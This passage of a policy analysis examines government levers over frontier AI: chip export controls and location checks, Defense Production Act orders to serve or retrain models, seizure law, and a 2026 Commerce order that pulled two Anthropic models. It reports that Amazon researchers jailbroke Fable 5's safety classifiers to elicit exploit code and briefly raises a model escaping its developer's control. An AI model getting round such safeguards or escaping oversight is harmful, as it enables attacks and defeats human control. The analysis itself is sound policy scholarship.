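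Moonshot's experience supports both sides of the argument about whether export controls work, and is consistent with the controls slowing Chinese developers without stopping them. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said that the lack of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. The controls may therefore have encouraged some of the improvements that now help Chinese developers catch up. But Moonshot still ran short of chips when K3 became popular. It also needs more Blackwell chips, which US rules restrict, to train its much larger next model, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*.

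Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A datacenter is easy to see from above, but officials have trouble tracking individual chips once a distributor has resold them, as the wide range suggests.

### Location checks and remote disabling

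Some researchers and members of Congress want to use the chips themselves to verify where they are. In the simplest proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai couldn't be passed off as one in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, because its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

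Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The method can therefore confirm a region but not an address. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a machine near the server and move the chip elsewhere. And a location check doesn't identify the user, so a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia would pass.

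Remote disabling would go further. A separate RAND report from 2024, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, discusses chips that need a signed digital licence to keep working. The chip would count its use and stop when the licence ran out unless it was renewed. A smuggled chip would then become useless even if nobody knew where it was. But this would require new hardware, and the millions of chips already in datacenters would keep running without a licence.

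The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law, require sellers to report diverted chips, and have the government study further security features. Congress did not pass it in 2025. The AI OVERWATCH Act would control sales more directly by letting Congress review and block chip exports to China, much as it can for arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill in January 2026, but both chambers have to pass it before it can go to the president.

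Nvidia objects to built-in controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a hidden way to disable a chip would also give hackers and hostile states a way in. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that officials could access, which researchers found had serious flaws. He also argued that such controls would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had some reason to worry, since China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia also has a financial interest in opposing the controls, which might reduce its foreign sales.

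Reber's argument is stronger against remote disabling than against location checks. A location check doesn't require the ability to stop the chip, and in December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software for customers to track their chips' locations. A disabling system would be much more dangerous if it failed. Someone who stole the licence-signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attack on the licensing service could shut down legitimate datacenters worldwide.

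Chip licensing would also give a new party, the licence issuer, power over other companies' models. The issuer could stop Claude from running at COLOSSUS without the agreement of SpaceX or Anthropic. If the issuer were a US agency, it could also stop a model from running in a datacenter in Frankfurt.

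## How a state can force a company to serve, or take it over

Disabling chips lets a government stop a model from running, but it doesn't make a developer supply one. The main US law for compelling supply is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. A government that wanted more than the Act allows might try to seize the model or the whole company, which would require legal authority and possibly a lot of money.

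### The Defense Production Act

The best-established power in the Defense Production Act is the priority order. Officials give a defence contract a rating, and the company generally has to accept the contract, fill it before unrated work and pass the rating on to its suppliers. Agencies regularly use these orders, including for software and IT services, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

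The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The government has barely used the power since, according to the former military appeals judge James Baker, whose research Rozenshtein cites. Courts have therefore had little chance to decide its limits.

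The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that there is no other way to meet the military's needs without seriously disrupting civilian supplies. An order that only put one agency ahead of one company's other customers probably wouldn't need these findings.

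The government can also use the Act to demand information. In October 2023, President Biden used this power in an executive order requiring AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests, and who held their model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power remained in the Act. Some Republicans had called Biden's reporting rules overreach, and Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth's threat went much further.

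Wilfully disobeying a priority or allocation order is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The Act also protects companies that obey from having to pay customers damages for delays the order causes. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

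Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The expiry date had been September 30, but a temporary spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved it. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the bill became law on September 2. A few sections never expire, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service). They include the protection for companies that obey and the government's power to review foreign investments, but not the power to issue priority orders.

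Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 extensions of the Defense Production Act since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts. They can arguably still place new orders under existing rated contracts, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone.

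A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president give priority to government contracts only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies without asking Congress first.

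### Three demands on a developer

The Act clearly allows the government to order Anthropic to sell it the existing Claude before serving other customers. If Anthropic's machines were fully booked, the company would have to slow down the Oregon insurer's claims to make room for an army analyst. Because ratings pass down to suppliers, the order could also give Anthropic priority for the computing capacity it rents to do the work.

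A priority order normally gets the government the same product as other customers, on the usual terms. The regulations let a company reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.

The second demand, for the existing model without the usage policy, was probably what Hegseth had in mind. In Rozenshtein's account, the government would say that it wants the same weights with the same abilities under a different contract. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of the service, so the government is demanding a product that the company doesn't offer to anyone.

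Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though the legal analyst Charlie Bullock considers neither side's argument a "slam dunk". Facts that emerged later in Lin's court seem to help the government. Anthropic's executives testified that the company couldn't monitor or block anything on military networks, so removing the two bans from the contract wouldn't change the software.

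The government could go further and order Anthropic to train a new Claude that wouldn't refuse military tasks. This is the hardest demand to defend, because it isn't clear that the Act lets the government make a company produce something it doesn't already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security say it does. Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and didn't. The regulations partly support Baker, since they let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

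The text of the Act gives the government an argument, because its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has become suspicious of officials who find very large powers in vague laws, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. It recently applied the doctrine in striking down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude might also help Anthropic, because the majority emphasised that the restrictions are in the weights. If so, a Claude without them is a different product.

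Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's choices about how its model behaves are like a newspaper's editorial choices, an order to reverse them would make the company express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment protects some decisions companies carry out through algorithms. Several justices questioned how far that protection extends, and it is unclear whether it covers training a model.

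| Demand | Government's best argument | Developer's best argument | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the existing model to the state first | Priority orders cover existing products and services | The government must accept the usual terms | Clear |
| Sell it without usage limits | The weights are the same, and the president can set conditions on allocation | No customer can buy the service without limits | Disputed, perhaps leaning towards the government |
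| Train a new model without the limits | The Act covers developing critical technology | The Act doesn't clearly require new products, and the order may violate free speech | Disputed, leaning towards the developer |

Hegseth never had to defend any of these demands in court, because he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as too important for the military to do without and the other as too dangerous to use. An untested power can still help the government in negotiations, because a company that isn't sure it would win in court may prefer to settle.

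### Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone

The closest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to produce a version of its operating system without that protection, so the FBI could try every possible code.

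Only Apple could do this easily, because iPhones accept only operating software signed with Apple's secret key. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in a public letter. The company estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the software would endanger other customers if it leaked, that computer code is a form of speech, and that Congress had never given courts the power to demand such work.

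The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their existing powers. On February 29, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in New York, rejected a similar request about a drug dealer's phone. He concluded the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer".

No higher court settled the question. In March, the day before a hearing in the San Bernardino case, the government said someone outside the company had shown it a possible way into the phone. It soon confirmed that the method worked and dropped its request.

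The government would have a stronger case against an AI developer under the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that law to compel companies to produce things. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product. Retraining Claude would also be a much vaguer task than removing the iPhone's limit on passcode guesses. A court could check whether an iPhone still erased itself after ten tries, but it would struggle to decide whether Anthropic had removed enough of Claude's caution, or whether the new model was worse because the company hadn't tried hard enough.

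The FBI eventually got what it wanted from someone else. The Department of War could likewise buy another company's model or hire specialists to retrain a copy of Claude. Using an open-weight model would be easier still, since the department could remove its restrictions without anyone's permission.

### Truman and the steel mills

A president who couldn't get a company to cooperate might try to take it over. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He believed a stoppage would endanger American troops, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government, and the steelworkers stayed at work.

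The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. When Congress wrote the labour law of 1947, it had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes but decided against it. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to act, but it had done nothing. After the ruling, the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

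Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson divided presidential actions into three groups, according to what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
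- When the action goes against what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts should uphold the action only if the Constitution gives the president exclusive control of the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had passed laws for taking property in particular circumstances, and Truman hadn't used any of them.

One of those laws was the Defense Production Act. Title II of the original Act let the government requisition property, but the government told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the Act no longer provides that procedure.

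If Congress passed a law authorising the president to take over an AI company, the president's power would be at its greatest. The company could still claim compensation and argue that the government was punishing it for its opinions, but it would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the president had acted without Congress's approval.

If the president seized the company on national security grounds without any such law, the case would look much like Truman's. Government lawyers would say that the seizure falls in the zone of twilight, because Congress has never considered seizing AI companies and letting a power expire isn't the same as forbidding it. The company would answer that Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property, took it away, and kept only milder powers. The company's argument seems better, and the result in Youngstown supports the company even if the government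 is right about the zone of twilight.

The government might claim that older laws already authorise a takeover. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses to fill an order for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Another law allows the seizure of plants in wartime or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both laws for factories, so a court would have to decide whether a model is an article and whether a rented datacenter is the developer's plant. The major questions doctrine would weigh against a broad reading.

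### What the government would owe

If the government lawfully seized closed weights, it would probably owe the owner compensation under Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto. Courts usually set the amount at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They consider what the owner has lost rather than what the government has gained. The owner therefore couldn't charge more because a stolen-election plot or an enemy attack had made the model extremely valuable to the army.

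How much the government owes depends heavily on what it takes. For example, a developer might have shares worth $500 billion and a new model that cost $4 billion to train. The developer expects the model to earn $30 billion in profit before newer models replace it. A licence for the government's own use would normally cost $1 billion.

| What the state takes | What the developer loses | Rough compensation |
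|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights for its own use | The licence fee | $1 billion |
| Exclusive rights to the weights | The model's expected profit, less the $10 billion it could still earn by moving customers to an older model | $20 billion |
| The whole company | All its models, contracts and future business | $500 billion, paid to the shareholders |

The copy costs the least because the developer keeps the original and its other customers. This assumes the government keeps the weights secret and uses them only for itself. If it gave them to a rival, the developer could lose most of the $30 billion. An accidental leak might do as much damage, but a court might treat it as negligence instead of a taking, which could make it harder for the developer to recover the money.

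When the state takes exclusive rights, the main argument would be about the profits the model would have earned. A court would probably hear experts estimate these. The $4 billion training cost is a poor guide, since spending more on training doesn't reliably produce a better model. The government would point out that models lose their lead quickly, since the best open model is only about three months behind the best public closed ones. The developer would reply that customers don't all leave when a rival catches up.

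The developer would also keep its staff and methods, and could train another model. If the government prohibited that too, it would be taking much more than one set of weights, and the price would rise toward that of the whole company.

The stock market provides a price for the whole company, but the government may already have affected it. A threat of seizure would make investors sell, and the company's market value might fall from $500 billion to $300 billion before the government acted. Courts generally ignore a fall in value that the taking itself causes, because otherwise the government could buy property more cheaply by first announcing a plan to take it. It would be harder to decide whether to ignore losses caused by earlier measures. If a supply chain designation had driven customers away a year before the seizure, the company would argue that the designation was part of the same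 plan, and the government would argue that it was a separate and lawful decision.

Like Monsanto, the company usually couldn't insist on payment first. It would have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, and might wait years for an award with interest.

The government could also get some control with much less money, for example by buying part of the company.

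### Using patents and copyrights without permission

The US government already has the right to use other people's patents and copyrights under 28 U.S.C. § 1498. A patent owner can't get a court order to stop the government's unlicensed use of an invention, and can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The law also covers contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent. A similar rule applies to copyrighted works.

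Suppose Anthropic held a patent on a faster way of running large models. The Department of War could hire another company to use the method on military machines, and Anthropic could only ask for payment. A court might award a reasonable royalty, based on what the two sides would have agreed in a licence negotiation.

Section 1498 is much less useful for obtaining Claude itself. It doesn't cover trade secrets, which are the developer's best legal protection for weights, and it doesn't require anyone to hand anything over. The government can read a patent because patents are public, but an agency can't use closed weights without a copy of them.

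Section 1498 would matter more if the government already had a copy of the model, as it did when Claude ran on military networks. If the department retrained that copy, Section 1498 would prevent Anthropic from using patent or copyright law to stop it. Anthropic could still sue for breach of contract and misuse of a trade secret, but those claims would also normally lead to compensation rather than an order to stop.

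### Whether a seized company would still work

A state could get a working model much more easily than it could keep the system among the best in the world. The military already had copies of Claude that ran without Anthropic's help, and a government that took the weights and the serving software could run more copies.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that force could destroy what the government wanted. The author spent several years on the technical side of a frontier developer and describes an imaginary confrontation with Anthropic. The government first gets a model on its own terms, but within about three months better closed models are available elsewhere. It asks for the newest one and finds that the model refuses some military tasks. It then forces Anthropic to train a version that doesn't.

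In the scenario, Anthropic delivers that version but takes twice as long as usual. Staff stop working late and spend more time documenting decisions to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors then worry that the government might take more, so the company finds it harder to raise money for the computing capacity it has already promised to buy. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats, and requires security clearances and extra reporting, which slow the work further. By the end, the government controls the company, but the company has fallen behind its competitors.

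The scenario is invented, and each step could go differently, but its point about staff is persuasive. Much of what a developer knows isn't written down, such as its researchers' sense of which experiments to trust and why a training run is going wrong, and a government can't confiscate that. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough to leave. jhallard notes that Meta hired leading researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each but hadn't regained a leading position by early 2026.

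In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage they had. When the board fired Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but if the staff had left, it would have been in charge of an almost empty company. A government could give employees better reasons to stay, such as patriotism in a war, and some might welcome its involvement. It could also pressure the many researchers who need visas, though that might drive them abroad.

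Truman's seizure of the steel mills had less of this problem. The steelworkers wanted a raise but didn't object to making steel for the army, and the mills' equipment would have been just as useful a year later. A government would find an AI company much harder to run if the staff objected to its plans.

Taking over an AI company would also be difficult because the machines it uses often belong to someone else. A government that took over Anthropic would get its leases along with its weights, and would have to keep paying the rent or find other machines. SpaceX could still end its contract with 90 days' notice once the contract allowed it. The Defense Production Act might help. The government could place priority orders for computing capacity with SpaceX, Amazon or Google. Because these companies already sell computing capacity, such orders would fall under the Act's clearest power.

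An American seizure order has no direct force in another country. If the US government took over Claude's developer, it could tell the company to shut down a copy of Claude running in Frankfurt or move that copy's work to Oregon. But the German datacenter operator would still have the machines. German courts could decide what American officials were allowed to do there, and might also have to decide whether the new management had authority to act for the company.

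Finally, a seized company would have to keep developing its model. It would need to fix security flaws, adapt its software to new chips and train new models as rivals improve. Customers help pay for this work, and their use of the model shows where it fails. If businesses left because they didn't want the government handling their data, the company would lose some of the income and information it needed for the next model.

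An agency that wanted to translate documents might be content with the same model for several years, while one trying to find flaws in an enemy's networks would want the best available. Seizure therefore works better for getting a particular ability quickly than for staying ahead for long.

Automation could weaken researchers' leverage. jhallard admits that developers are trying to automate their own research, which would make them less dependent on people who can resign. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers is difficult to coerce, but if 15 executives directed mostly automated work, the company would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government that waited a few years might find a takeover easier than it would be now, provided it got the AI systems doing the research as well as the finished model.

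### If Congress changes the law

Congress could remove most of the legal obstacles by changing the law, and jhallard assumes it would if the stakes were high enough. It could restore the power to requisition property, state plainly that the Defense Production Act covers training new models, and extend Section 1498 to trade secrets. A president acting under such laws would have the strongest authority in Jackson's scheme, and arguments about vague wording would mostly disappear.

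Congress can't remove the constitutional limits this way. It would still have to pay for property it took, and courts could still strike down an order that violated freedom of speech. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also bans most forced labour. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that military conscription isn't forced labour in that sense, and in 1950 Congress passed a special draft for doctors. Congress might try something similar with AI researchers, though forcing them to come to work wouldn't guarantee that they had good ideas.

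So far, Congress has been moving to limit the government's power to compel companies. The bill to renew the Defense Production Act for five years would restrict priority orders, and the latest extension lasts only until December 11. But Congress passed the original Act within months of the start of the Korean War. After a serious attack or a sudden advance by China, it could just as quickly grant new powers that close the gaps a developer might rely on in the present law.

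## How a state can stop a model: the US export order of June 2026

A government can much more easily make a company stop offering a model than make it build one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order by letter, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The department relied on export control law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales. It lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on its legality.

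### From June 2 to June 30

At the start of June, official policy was voluntary cooperation with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

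Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, before the voluntary scheme was ready. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and only these kept customers from using the same abilities. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks.

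Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon had mixed interests because it was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

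Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, wouldn't confirm Jassy's role when a member of Congress asked about it in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call."

Accounts differ on what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) doesn't mention such a request. Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 without specific details, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the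 models down.

Bloomberg later obtained the letter, and News Times ran its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

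Anthropic could legally have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic also needed a licence to serve a French student in Boston. A business customer such as the Oregon insurer would have had to identify every foreign employee who might send a request. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

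Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the two sides then negotiated daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission included those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it didn't cover Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

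In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. He didn't set criteria for doing so or promise a hearing first.

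### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic said it had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could write the code that demonstrated the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

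Anthropic's evidence is fairly persuasive about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but less reassuring about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but it expected someone eventually would. An official who had just learned of the problem might reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts investigated. That would be a good argument for a short pause, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic so little information or why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards.

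Semafor reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, a narrower order about those partners might have dealt with the problem.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

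### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department regulates exports of technology with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Companies can normally look up whether a product needs a licence. The letter to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one to restrict access to a product for every foreigner in the world.

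Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

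Neither provision settles whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. That depends on whether the user is considered to have received the weights, access to the model, or the answer.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected foreign employees who work directly with the model, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

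To restrict ordinary users, the government had to treat access to the model as an export. For users inside the United States, it relied on the deemed export rule, under which an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in the same office is exporting it to China. The rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program).

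A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". When Commerce revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access isn't enough.

Commerce's treatment of cloud services also favours Anthropic. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that letting a foreigner use software remotely isn't an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That suggests many members thought Commerce lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

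The government could reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release, because a foreign company can use Claude's answers to build an imitation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make one answer from Claude a release. The distillation argument is also much weaker for someone asking for help with a spreadsheet than for someone sending millions of prompts.

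The government's best argument probably concerns the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. If Fable 5 gave a user in another country instructions for making a hacking tool, the user would clearly have received the information, so there would be less doubt that a release had occurred.

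But most answers contain nothing of the kind. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that it couldn't rely on Anthropic's filters to catch the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether it could. Lutnick's letter also named the models as the controlled items, rather than particular kinds of answer, and didn't identify any hacking tools the models might help to make.

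The provisions Lutnick cited also have difficulties. Mayer Brown accepts that the public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But § 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Lutnick restricted citizens of every country, including close allies. The government could argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore or Canada. That is a reasonable practical point, but the same reasoning would justify extending almost any restriction on one country to the whole world.

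On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said § 4817 requires. They also asked what evidence he had and whether other available models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the is-informed letter and didn't need to, because such letters don't go through the same process as licence applications. He may be right about these letters in general, but his answer doesn't settle whether § 4817 adds its own requirement.

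The government might have used other laws, but they have gaps too. The Biden administration put model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025. The Treasury Department can restrict some cloud services through economic sanctions, but the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review.

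Overall, Commerce had a plausible argument for controlling some of Fable's answers and a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign user.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its legal technology platform around Fable 5. It sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued, among other claims, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act (MLex summary, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

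Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion v. United States therefore set no precedent. Legion might have lost even if it had read the export rules correctly, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court.

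The timing also shows how hard it is to contest this kind of order. A developer loses customers every day that its model is offline, so it has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing. If the negotiations succeed, the customers who sued have little left to ask the court for.

### What the letter could reach

Commerce could stop the two models without holding their weights or the machines they ran on, because Anthropic and its partners could switch the models off and had good reason to obey. Someone who wilfully violates the 2018 Act can go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic publicly called the order disproportionate but complied.

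The power to stop the models also gave the government some influence over the other powers. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards before the controls ended, although nobody had shown that the government could legally order the change. For four days, a list attached to Lutnick's letter determined which outside organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models that make major advances relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing and research.

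But Commerce got this control only over models that Anthropic could still withdraw. If Anthropic had delivered Fable 5 to a customer's own network, as it had delivered Claude Gov to the military, Anthropic couldn't have turned that copy off. Commerce could also have sent the customer an order, but the order would have worked only if the customer obeyed it.

An order can't recall published weights either. A letter to an American developer might stop it from publishing the next version, but wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. An American letter would have had little force against Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, a model that Anthropic says could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

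The order also didn't stop Anthropic from using or improving the models internally, because it restricted foreigners' access and American employees could keep working on them. A government worried that a model might escape its developer's control would need a different kind of order, since an escape could happen before the developer had any customers.

### Pressure on other developers

No similar letter to another developer has become public. Since is-informed letters are private, there could be some that nobody has disclosed.

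OpenAI accepted restrictions without a public order. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. It said the government had requested the limited release, which it called a "short-term step" towards wider release.

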